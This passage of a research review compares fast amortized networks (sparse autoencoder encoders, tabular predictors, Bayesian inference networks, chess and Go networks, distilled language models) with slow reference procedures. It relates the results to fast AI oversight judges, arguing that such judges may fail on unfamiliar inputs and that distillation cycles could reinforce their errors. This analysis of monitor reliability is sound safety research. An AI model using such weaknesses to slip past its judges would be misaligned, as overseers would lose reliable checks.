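- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer
- sparse coding, which optimizes every code separately and learns its own dictionary along the way
- inference-time optimization, which keeps a trained sparse autoencoder's dictionary but optimizes the code for each input

In the fairest comparison, every method used the true dictionary and had to find only the codes. Inference-time optimization, starting from the standard encoder's codes, scored highest, and the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder. In another test, the researchers trained the two one-pass encoders directly on the true codes. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 measurements and 20 active features. A single hidden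 layer therefore recovered part of the loss without optimizing the codes separately for each input.

In practice the dictionary is unknown too. When the methods had to learn it from 1,024 training samples, the standard encoder, the MLP and inference-time optimization reached similar scores, while sparse coding scored over 10% higher. But sparse coding also learned a better dictionary than the standard autoencoder, so its lead is not purely an amortization gap, which compares two answers within the same model.

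*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated errors caused by the fast encoder from errors caused by the learned dictionary. In tests with 50 to 200 features and enough measurements, an iterative algorithm with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly, while several types of sparse autoencoder leveled off at scores of 0.2 to 0.5. Running the same algorithm with the autoencoder's learned dictionary hardly improved the codes, so most of the loss came from wrong feature directions, which more training data did not correct. As with the adapting generator, training a model together with a fast encoder can make the model itself worse, and the amortization gap does not include that loss.

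*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an encoder with a slower algorithm while holding the dictionary fixed, for autoencoders in which each feature connects to only seven input dimensions. About 82% of the features the two methods chose were the same. Recalculating the features' strengths reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 and made the process 2.6 times slower. For an ordinary, fully connected sparse autoencoder, the slower algorithm was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

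O'Neill and colleagues also tried three of their encoding methods on a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They trained each on 768-dimensional activity from layer 9, using 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and a dictionary of 16,896 features. The per-input method, a form of sparse coding with 100 optimization steps, had the worst normalized reconstruction error, at 0.070, compared with 0.061 for the standard encoder and 0.055 for the MLP. However, it used only about 19 features per input, compared with 36 for the standard encoder and 31 for the MLP, and the researchers had not tuned it for this scale. They then had GPT-4o write explanations of 500 features from each method and tested how well the explanations predicted when the features were active. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for the other two.

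This experiment shows that a more powerful encoder need not produce less understandable features, which had been a common worry. It does not measure the amortization gap, because each method learned its own dictionary and nobody knows the true codes. Reconstruction error is also a poor substitute for correctness. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) compared one version of its autoencoder with a standard one in 300 matched runs on synthetic image data. The paper's version recovered the true concepts better every time, even though it always reconstructed the data worse.

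O'Neill and colleagues' formulas give 528 arithmetic operations per input for the standard autoencoder in the small synthetic setting, about 12,800 for an MLP with 256 hidden units, and about 70,500 for 100 steps of inference-time optimization. At the GPT-2 dimensions, one optimization step takes about as many operations as a full pass through the standard autoencoder. But when training is included, sparse coding in the synthetic test with an unknown dictionary used about as many operations in total as the MLP with 256 hidden units.

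### Why these figures do not carry over to judges

The variational autoencoder results show that trained inference networks can lose a measurable amount even on their own training data, and that this loss can exceed the loss from the restricted form of the answer. They don't show how often a fast judge would reach the wrong verdict, partly because a loss in nats doesn't translate directly into a rate of wrong verdicts. Suppose a slow judge is certain that an answer is acceptable. A student that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 nats, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, yet both accept the answer. At a probability of 0.4, the loss rises by a smaller amount, to 0.92, but the student wrongly rejects the answer.

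The tasks also differ in ways that could make a judge's gap larger or smaller. A variational autoencoder's generator adapts to its encoder during training, which makes the encoder's task easier, but whether an answer is harmful does not depend on which judge assesses it. The autoencoder's slow procedure is also simpler. For the Gaussian MNIST model, it adjusts 50 means and 50 variances until the ELBO stops rising, whereas a reasoning judge may have to follow an argument or check a calculation. But a fast judge built from a language model has far more capacity than an encoder with two layers of 200 units, and greater capacity reduced the gap on training data in these experiments.

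## Experiments that locate the error on particular inputs

An average gap of 1.3 nats could mean that an encoder loses a little on every image or a lot on a few, and we can't tell which from the averages in the variational autoencoder experiments. Hülskamp and colleagues could tell the two cases apart because they compared a fast network's individual predictions with near-exact answers that each took more than a million steps to compute.

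### The network and its slow reference

They studied prior-data fitted networks, the one-pass table predictors mentioned earlier. The random generator that produces the synthetic training tables serves as the Bayesian prior, and the network outputs the probability of each label for a new row. The ideal output averages the predictions of all the rules that could have produced the table's labels, weighting each rule by its posterior probability. When the labels are yes or no, the network can output any probability, so there is no approximation gap and any departure from the ideal average is amortization error.

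Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard slow way to compute such averages. It moves through the possible rules in small random steps that favor rules consistent with the data, so in the long run it visits each rule in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited rules' predictions approaches the exact answer as the number of steps grows.

MCMC also requires a formula for how probable the labels are under each rule, and the generators used to train the best current networks have no usable one. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore trained networks on tables from a simpler generator, in which a small neural network with random weights turns each row into a probability of "yes". They tested on 512 such rules for each of two sizes of labeling network, with tables of 4 to 4,096 rows. For each table they ran 24 MCMC chains of 60,000 steps. Adding more than about 12 chains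 hardly improved the pooled prediction, which suggests that it was close to exact. In earlier work MCMC had predicted worse than the fast network, so it could not serve as a standard.

### Few inputs, not few tables

On average, the networks came very close to the reference, and MCMC's lead in average loss was small. But the remaining error was concentrated in a small share of inputs, where an input is one new row together with its table. With 64-row tables, the 10% of inputs with the largest KL divergence from the reference accounted for 60% to 66% of the total divergence. With 1,024 rows or more, they accounted for over 80%. The worst 10% of tasks never accounted for more than a third of the total, so the error came mostly from particular rows rather than particular tables.

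With 4,096 rows, 20% of the inputs accounted for 80% of the divergence. Hülskamp and colleagues say these inputs are near the decision boundary, where both labels are about equally likely. In their appendix, they describe them as the inputs with the smallest predicted probability of label 1. That wording is probably a slip, because such inputs would be confident predictions of the other label.

Part of this concentration may come from the measure itself, because the same error in the odds produces a much larger divergence near the boundary. Suppose the network's odds of "yes" are 20% too low on every input. Where the exact probability is 0.5, the network outputs 0.44 and the divergence is 0.0062 nats. Where it is 0.99, the network outputs 0.988 and the divergence is 0.00027 nats, about 23 times smaller. Smaller errors do seem to have been widespread. With 4,096 rows, the network's prediction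 fell outside the range of all 24 chains on more than a third of inputs, far more than the 10% that dominate the total.

The reference is also least reliable near the boundary, because the chains disagree most there. The researchers can't separate the network's error from MCMC's on any single input, but they can across all inputs together. The network's divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain with 64 rows and 5.5 times with 4,096. A routine calibration check would have missed the errors in many individual predictions, because the network, averaged over inputs, was neither overconfident nor underconfident to any important degree.

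Near the decision boundary, a small error can easily change the network's decision but lowers its accuracy only slightly. If the exact probability of "yes" is 0.52 and the network outputs 0.48, it predicts "no" and is right on 48% of such inputs, while the exact answer would be right on 52%.

### What averaging several networks removes

The large generators used in practice have no reference, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of a network on separate data and compared them with each other. They split the average copy's error into a shared part, which remains after the copies' predictions are pooled, and a removable part, which comes from their disagreement. Suppose the exact probability is 0.8. If two copies output 0.7 and 0.9, their average error is 0.035 nats, and pooling removes all of it because the mean of the outputs is 0.8. If both output 0.7, their average error is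 0.026 nats, and pooling removes none of it.

The researchers then tested whether more training data or larger networks would eliminate the removable part. Estimation error fell roughly in proportion to 1/M as the number M of synthetic training tables grew, as theory predicts. They measured this error relative to a network trained on far more tables, so the trend does not show that the total error approaches zero. The share of real test cases on which two copies chose different labels fell quickly at first, then flattened beyond about 10,000 tables. From there to the largest training sets, it fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for the TabICLv2 architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for nanoTabPFN.

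Disagreement also fell slowly with model size, from 7.5% to 5.9% as TabICLv2 grew from 1.5 to 9 million parameters. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that extra capacity mainly reduces the error that all copies share, but they inferred this rather than measured it.

Pooling removed some of the loss. For table sizes within the range used in training, ensembles of four or eight copies improved the average log-probability of the true label on 30 real datasets by 1.7% to 3.1% over a single copy. An ensemble of networks of one size performed about as well as a single network of the next size up. Sampling variations around each trained network takes less compute than training more copies, but it added at most another 0.42%. This suggests that the important differences are between separate training runs rather than between small variations of one network's weights.

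The gain also persisted in networks with 27.5 million parameters. After each of three training stages, pooling eight copies improved the score by about 0.8% on 170 datasets. On the largest tables, the average copy improved by 6% between the first and last stages, while the benefit of pooling stayed about the same. Further training thus improved the copies without making them agree. Eight copies need eight times the computation for each prediction, but four copies gave about 85% of the benefit.

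### Inputs far from the training data

The results so far concern inputs like those in training, or real tables of roughly the expected kind. To test unusual inputs against a reference, Hülskamp and colleagues returned to the simple generator and multiplied every feature by 1.5, 2 or 3. The labeling rule stayed the same, so MCMC could still compute the correct answer. The network's loss relative to MCMC grew with the scaling factor for all tables of 64 rows or more. With 4,096 rows, it exceeded MCMC's own loss from not knowing the true rule.

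The features are four independent Gaussians with variance 1, so when the inputs are scaled by the largest factor, three, a typical row lies about 6 units from the center. Fewer than one training row in a million lies that far away. Networks trained on different mixes of table sizes had performed similarly on ordinary inputs, but their performance diverged on the scaled ones.

*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe failure. The network estimates ten unknown means from ten noisy measurements, a problem whose exact posterior is a simple formula. The means have a Gaussian prior centered on 0 with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. When all ten measurements were near 2, the correct posterior had a variance of 1/2 for each mean, but the network's variance fell to almost zero,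 so it gave a wrong answer with almost no uncertainty.

By the model's formula, about 3% of simulated training examples lie at least as far from the center as these measurements, or roughly 30 of the 1,024 that Mishra and colleagues used. The failure therefore began where training data were sparse, well before they ran out. Poor coverage is unsurprising with so few simulations in ten dimensions, and a larger training set might move the point of failure farther from the center.

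The same problem affected real data. Mishra and colleagues fitted a model of air passenger numbers to 15 European countries and compared their network with Stan, a widely used MCMC program. The network was highly inaccurate for many countries. They then added a training penalty based on Bayes' rule, which implies that

p(x|θ) p(θ) / q(θ|x)

has the same value for every parameter setting θ whenever q is the exact posterior. The penalty measures how much this ratio varies, and computing it for a real observation doesn't require the correct answer. Using unlabeled data from only eight countries, the retrained network agreed closely with Stan for all but one of the 15. But the method needs a formula, or at least a good estimate, for the probability of the data under each θ.

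When no reference is available, disagreement between copies of a network gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Hülskamp and colleagues compared 30 real datasets within their networks' training limits with 38 that exceeded those limits or had test data that differed systematically from the training rows. The median divergence between copies was about four times higher in the second group. The median rate at which copies gave different labels rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Higher disagreement makes datasets like those in the second group easier to flag for slow deliberation.

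### Contaminated data

Real data often contain errors that a model doesn't account for, and these can distort the results of both slow and fast inference. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that a converged MCMC run still returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. An amortized network can depart from that posterior and return an answer that reflects its training data and architecture instead. Only this departure is amortization error, and the remaining error comes from the assumed model.

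Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, describe a network that estimates the mean of a Gaussian from a handful of observations. Adding one outlier of 100 to 20 ordinary observations moves the exact formula's estimate by about 4.5, a huge error. The network's estimate moved by the same amount because the network had reproduced the exact answer under a model that doesn't allow for outliers.

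Their other test uses the drift diffusion model, which describes quick choices between two options. Evidence drifts noisily toward one of two boundaries, and the response time is how long it takes to reach one, plus a "non-decision time" for seeing the stimulus and pressing the key. On 471 clean simulated datasets, the network was as accurate as MCMC, with a typical error in the drift rate of 0.113, compared with 0.115 for MCMC.

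The researchers then replaced some responses with ones that took 0.01 seconds, as if the participant had pressed the key by accident. A single such response out of 100 in one experimental condition badly distorted the estimates. With several of them, the network's average estimate of the non-decision time became negative, which is impossible. Exact inference would also have been less accurate, because the non-decision time can't exceed the shortest response time, so one accidental key press forces the estimate below 0.01 seconds. But exact inference could not have made the estimate negative, so at least that part of the error came from amortization.

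Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) compared an amortized network directly with MCMC on contaminated data in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. They used the same kind of decision model and made 10% of responses unusually fast, unusually slow or a mixture of the two. On clean data, the network's posteriors were nearly the same as MCMC's, but on contaminated data the two disagreed considerably. Since both methods assumed the same wrong model, the disagreement is amortization error as long as the MCMC runs had converged.

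Schmitt and colleagues also found that extra capacity could hurt in a simpler problem with an exact solution. When the noise differed from training, a network that compressed each dataset into two numbers, the minimum needed, was not heavily affected, but one that used four made larger errors. Presumably the extra numbers responded to features of the data that had carried no information in training.

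Training on contaminated examples makes a network more tolerant of outliers but less accurate on clean data. When Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx replaced 10% of the simulated responses with draws from a distribution that produces many extreme values, the network tolerated contamination of up to about 25%, but its accuracy on clean data was 12% to 24% lower, depending on the parameter. The new training data also change the target, because the model now allows for outliers, so this method corrects the model as well as the network.

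Training with outliers did not always protect networks against larger ones. In the Gaussian problem, networks trained with milder outliers became sensitive again to extreme ones. But a decision-model network trained on contaminants of up to 20 seconds also resisted responses of 20 to 25 seconds.

### Which inputs count as atypical

An input can be atypical because it is rare in the training data, lies outside the range of the training data, is close to a decision boundary, or needs more steps of computation than a single pass provides. Some of these explanations have much stronger evidence than others.

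The evidence is strongest for inputs outside the training range. Both the scaled tables and the ten-means problem have a reference that stays correct for unusual inputs, and in both the error grew as the inputs moved outward. In *Divide-and-conquer*, by contrast, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the decision model inside the training range, drawing test parameters from a narrower distribution than the training parameters. The network's average errors in the drift rates were only 5% to 9% larger than MCMC's with 100 trials per condition, and 11% to 19% larger with 500.

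Among ordinary inputs, most of the error falls on those close to a decision boundary. Hülskamp and colleagues measured this directly, though KL divergence exaggerates the concentration and the reference is least reliable near the boundary. These errors also matter least for each individual decision.

The evidence that the inputs with the most removable error are rare under the training prior is less direct. Hülskamp and colleagues call this plausible in their results but state it as a finding in their discussion. They did not measure how rare these inputs were. An input near a decision boundary need not be rare, since a boundary can run through the middle of the training data. They could settle this with the simple Gaussian generator by computing each input's density and checking whether, at a fixed distance from the boundary, error rises as density falls.

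The experiments did vary how rare different table sizes were in training, with mixed results. On tables with 4,096 rows, a network that had seen few large tables in training diverged from the reference 11 times as much as a single chain did, compared with 5.5 times for a network that had seen many. This fits the explanation that the error comes from rarity in training. But the first network was also further off on tables with 64 rows, at 3.0 times compared with 1.7, although it had trained on more tables of about that size than the second.

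None of these experiments tests whether inputs that need more steps have larger errors. The closest result comes from a version of the simple generator with numerical labels. At intermediate table sizes, almost all of the gap came from tables with little noise, where a few rows determine the curve precisely and the network's predictions lagged behind MCMC's. Either too few layers or imperfect training could explain the lag. Board games and mathematics problems provide better tests because researchers can vary how much search or reasoning a case requires.

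The distinction between borderline and unfamiliar cases matters most for a fast judge. When a case is borderline, the slow judge may be nearly undecided too, so a different verdict does little harm. But the slow judge may still reach a clear answer on an unfamiliar case by reasoning, while the fast judge's training doesn't ensure that its output is reliable there.

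## Game-playing networks trained to imitate search

In board games, the teacher is a search procedure that examines possible continuations before choosing a move, and researchers can run the student network with or without that search.

### Expert iteration

These networks are usually trained to imitate Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations one at a time. Each simulation favors moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

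Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained networks to imitate this search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their method, expert iteration, repeats a cycle:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The search analyzes each position and usually finds a better move than the network's.
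3. The network trains on the search's results.
4. The search uses the new network to decide which moves to examine, which makes it stronger, and the cycle starts again.

In step 3, the network learns to predict the share of simulations that the search spent on each move. Anthony and colleagues compared this with training on the chosen move alone. Both networks picked a different move from the search in 47% to 48% of positions, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to score roughly 57% against the other. Its training penalized errors less when the search had split its simulations almost evenly between two moves, which gave more weight to positions where the choice mattered.

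With more training, the network closed the gap to the search it was trained to imitate, winning 87 of 162 games against it. That search was a weak teacher because it evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Using the network to guide the search produced a much stronger teacher, which beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search, without the network, produced a version that beat it in only 56%.

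*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses an independently developed version of the same cycle. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training moves the probabilities closer to those produced by the search, and the estimate closer to the game's actual result. The final version started from random play and trained on 29 million games.

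The network alone had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. A player rated d points below its opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

For a difference of 2,130 points, this comes to about one win in 211,000 games. The figure is an extrapolation, since no one played that many games, and effectively means "practically never". The network alone was still strong. By the same formula, it would score about 37% against the search-based AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Part of the gap comes from giving the search more thinking time than in training, where searches in AlphaGo Zero's first run took only about 0.4 seconds.

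### Chess without search

In AlphaGo Zero, the student is part of its own teacher. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, kept the two separate by using Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, as the teacher. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and, for every legal move in each position, gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute.

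Ruoss and colleagues' largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It predicts Stockfish's estimate for one move in one position, so choosing a move takes one forward pass for each legal move, or about 30 in total. In a tournament, they compared the network with Stockfish and with two programs that learned by self-play: AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

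| Program | One pass | One pass per legal move | With search | Expected score of one pass per legal move against search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | 6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | 7% |
| DeepMind's 270M network | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) | 9% |

The DeepMind network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and Stockfish solved 99.8%, so the network failed about 23 times as often. Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty.

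The network was rated 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The two groups of players may be hard to compare. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more fully than people do. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that it lost most of its defeats to programs through a single blunder in each game.

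The network's tactical blunders are the clearest sign that it lacks lookahead, but some of its other weaknesses have different causes. It receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it can't foresee a draw by repetition. It also sometimes fails to finish a won game, because the labels give every forced win the same value of 100%, whether checkmate is three moves away or five. The researchers partly fixed this by letting Stockfish, which had also supplied the training labels, choose among the top five moves when the network rated them all above 99%.

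### How much search extra training can replace

A better-trained network needs less search to reach the same strength. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex and varied how much each one searched. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, a player that needed 512 simulations per move would need about 34 with ten times the training computation, and two or three with a hundred times.

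Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. In his view, the two require different amounts of compute because search has to improve the answer for only one position, while training has to improve answers across all of them. The first tenfold increase in training requires additional compute equal to nine times the original run, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many moves the program will play. The measured rate at which training replaces search applies to average strength on a small board where near-perfect play is possible, and it may not hold for difficult positions in larger games.

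In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. Their network reached a rating of 2,374 with a single pass and 2,466 with one pass per legal move. The single-pass version was stronger than DeepMind's network, rated 2,299, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Part of the improvement came from an architecture designed for the geometry of the chessboard.

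The new network also improved the search, making Leela more than 100 points stronger than it was with an older network of similar size. Versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The top engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the ones above.

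Search does not always beat a better network. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another chess model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from search but took 30 times as long per move. CHSM8's networks, which use one pass per move, still scored between 48% and 60% against ChessLFM with search.

### Positions that need more steps

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested the Chessformer network on forced checkmates of different lengths, using one forward pass per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move preserved the forced mate.

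| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Little of the decline comes from longer puzzles giving the network more chances to fail. If the network were as accurate on every move as on mates in one, it would solve about 99.7% of the mates in five. Its accuracy was also lower on puzzles that people find hard, at 60.0% on those rated 2,400 or higher compared with 93.9% overall.

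These results support the idea that errors grow with the number of steps an input requires. But longer mates may also contain more unusual moves, such as sacrifices, and the rarity of those moves could explain some of the decline.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a Leela network fails many puzzles for reasons other than having too few layers. They read out the move it would have played after each of its 15 layers. In many failed puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move, but later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Of these "forgotten" puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to weaken its bias toward safe moves, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary puzzle set, the same kind of change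 raised accuracy from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

Sandmann and colleagues then gave the forgotten puzzles to the search that produces Leela's training targets. The search favored the right move in 99.4% of these puzzles, which the network gets wrong, and spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on that move. The researchers think such positions most likely never occurred in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that training didn't include. These puzzles are unusual in that a normally sensible preference for safety gives the wrong answer.

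The evidence is limited because Sandmann and colleagues did not measure how rare such positions are in training games. They also selected the 8,648 puzzles so that the network could find the rest of the solution once given the first move, which excludes many of the puzzles it handled worst.

Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, is a more drastic change of input. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539 in this variant. They gave no rating for Stockfish under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is amortization error.

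Training directly on difficult positions can weaken a network's overall play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the Chessformer network on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rated 2,400 or higher rose from 60% to 68%, but the network lost 258 Elo points and scored only 22% against the original. They attribute the loss to the difference between the puzzles and the positions that the network reaches in its own games. Training by self-play without search avoided this loss but added at most about 17 Elo points. It corrected only near misses, and the two best versions did not find the right move in any of the 390 positions where the network had given it a probability below 5%.

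### When search shares the network's error

Search can correct the network only if it examines the right move. In AlphaGo Zero's search, each move gets a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good, but the network gives one a probability of 50% and the other 1%. The search will try the first move about 49 times before it tries the second. If the network also overestimates the positions that follow the first move, the search will try that move even more times before turning to the second.

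Sandmann and colleagues found this effect in Leela. With enough search, Leela solved the forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search with the final layer's probabilities than with the previous layer's. On puzzles the network already solved, the final layer's probabilities made the search more efficient.

In extreme cases, even a very long search fails. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela did not find after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a different first move. The network gave that move only about twice the probability of the correct one, which explains only part of the imbalance. The solution also sacrifices material, and the benefit does not show until the search reaches the checkmate.

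*Impartial Games* (2022) describes another forced mate that Leela overlooked and notes that traditional engines, which use a different kind of search, would typically find such a mate almost at once. These are individual positions, some designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often search repeats the network's error. Still, they suggest that a slow procedure is a better check on a fast one if it doesn't depend on the fast one's initial output.

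### Exact rules and a known winner

A game program can calculate exactly what position follows from each move, and the rules determine who has won. Search therefore relies partly on facts that the network can't distort, and AlphaGo Zero also trains on the correct result of every finished game. A judge that reasons about whether an answer is honest or harmful has no such check, so longer reasoning may only make a mistake more elaborate. Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to use a similar training cycle for AI oversight, could therefore reinforce the judge's errors in each round.

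A fast judge will probably also have far fewer training examples than a game-playing network, because a reasoned verdict takes much more computation than Stockfish used to label a move in 50 milliseconds.

The Elo gaps can't be converted into error rates for a judge either. A chess player makes dozens of moves in a game, and one serious error can lose it. A network that blundered on 2% of its moves, independently, would blunder at least once in about 55% of 40-move games. A judge decides each case separately, so a 2% error rate would affect only 2% of its cases. Puzzle accuracy is a closer comparison because it doesn't depend on a whole game, but puzzles are positions with one clearly best line, which are much less common in ordinary play.

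## Language models trained to answer without written reasoning

Language models deliberate by writing out their reasoning, but the same model can also answer immediately. Researchers can therefore train a model on answers it reached by reasoning, so that it learns to give them without writing the reasoning first.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Their title uses psychologists' names for slow, effortful thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). The procedure needs questions but no correct answers:

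1. The model answers each question several times, using a slow method that produces intermediate text.
2. The researchers keep the majority answer, or drop the question if there isn't one.
3. They discard the intermediate text.
4. They fine-tune the same model, which means training it further, to give the kept answers directly.

The slow method depended on the task. For two puzzles, the model rephrased the question in more detail and then answered the new version. One puzzle is to join the last letters of some words, so "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The other is to say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others leave it alone. For trivia questions with a misleading opinion, the model rewrote the prompt without the opinion before answering. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it wrote a chain of thought.

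| Task | Original model, direct answer | Teacher (slow method) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Trivia without one | 73.8% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student roughly matched or beat its teacher on every task except the math problems, where it did no better than the original model. A method for judging other models' answers also still worked after distillation.

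These successes are less impressive than they look. The coin question needs only a yes or no, but the student's answers averaged about 50 tokens, so some of them may have included working. When Yu and colleagues added "Flip means reverse. Answer the Yes or No question" to the prompt, the accuracy of the original model's direct answers rose from 56.1% to 66.8%, so half of the teacher's lead on that task had little to do with reasoning. On the 50 trivia questions without an opinion, the student answered only two or three more correctly than the original model.

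### How a student can beat its teacher

Majority voting can make the training answers much better than the teacher's individual attempts. Suppose a teacher is right in 45% of its attempts at every question, and its wrong answers are all different. With eight attempts per question, the right answer appears at least twice about 94% of the time, which is enough to win the vote. But if the teacher always gets the same 45% of questions right and makes the same mistake every time on each of the others, voting changes nothing.

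The math problems were closer to the second case. Ten votes raised the teacher's test accuracy only from 52.8% to 59.4%, but it would have exceeded 99% if the errors had been scattered. As a result, about 43% of the math student's training answers were wrong.

Voting can't fully explain the last-letter result, because a student trained without the filter still reached 87.5%, even though more than half of its training answers were probably wrong. A network can learn the right rule from such data if the wrong answers have nothing in common, because then only the right answers follow a consistent rule.

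Much of the gain also didn't depend on the slow method. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, its accuracy on last letters rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, more than half of the total improvement. The distillation run took only three training steps, so the model could probably do the task already and mainly needed to learn how to interpret the question. On coin flips, training on direct answers gave an accuracy of 54.5%, slightly worse than no training, so the student's improvement there did come from the teacher.

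### What the consistency filter leaves out

The filter improved average accuracy wherever Yu and colleagues tested it, but it may remove the inputs for which deliberation is most useful. A model's repeated attempts presumably disagree more often on hard questions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are subtle, and that the filter keeps the cases the teacher answers consistently, which are 880 of the 900 plain cases but only 40 of the subtle ones. Subtle cases then make up about 4% of the training set instead of 10%, and the ones that remain are probably the least subtle.

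The experiments don't test this inference. Yu and colleagues report average accuracy with and without the filter, but not accuracy on the kind of question the filter rejects. They could check by grouping the test questions by how consistently the teacher answers them and comparing the two students on each group.

The filter can be harmless. In the last-letter experiment, the student got 98% of the unfiltered test questions right, since the same rule works for every list of words. Filtering is riskier when hard cases need a different rule from easy ones, which seems likely for a judge. In the judging experiment, the filter dropped every pair of answers for which the teacher's preference changed when their order was reversed.

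The filter does not explain the failure on GSM8K, because 7,461 of the dataset's 7,473 training problems passed it. Thousands of wrong answers got through because a majority vote measures agreement, not correctness.

### Removing the reasoning a little at a time

Yu and colleagues deleted all the intermediate text at once, whereas Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed it gradually. They first trained a model to write out every step of a calculation followed by the answer. They then cut a few tokens from the start of the steps, trained the model on the shortened examples, and repeated this until only the question and answer were left. Given 12 × 34, for example, the model at first writes 48 + 360 before 408, but by the end of training it writes 408 immediately.

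| Task and model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The multiplication result shows that a student can fail to learn a task from its teacher's final answers even when a fast model is capable of the task. With the right weights, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplies 9-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing out the steps, and 11 times faster than when it writes them out. Training on answers alone did not produce such weights, even with 808,000 examples.

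On GSM8K, the method recovered only part of the accuracy lost by answering directly: 43% for Mistral 7B, 61% for GPT-2 Small and 7% for Phi-3. GPT-2 Small could not manage 11-digit multiplication with every step removed, but with some steps left in, it reached over 70% accuracy at four times the speed of full written working. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data, instead of 8, gave worse results on 7-digit multiplication.

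Deng and colleagues also had far more math problems than Yu and colleagues, about 378,000 compared with 7,461. Mistral 7B scored 38% on GSM8K when trained on answers alone, while the Llama 2 student, which is ten times larger, scored 7%. The models differ in other ways, but having few training examples, many with wrong answers, probably explains part of Llama's low score.

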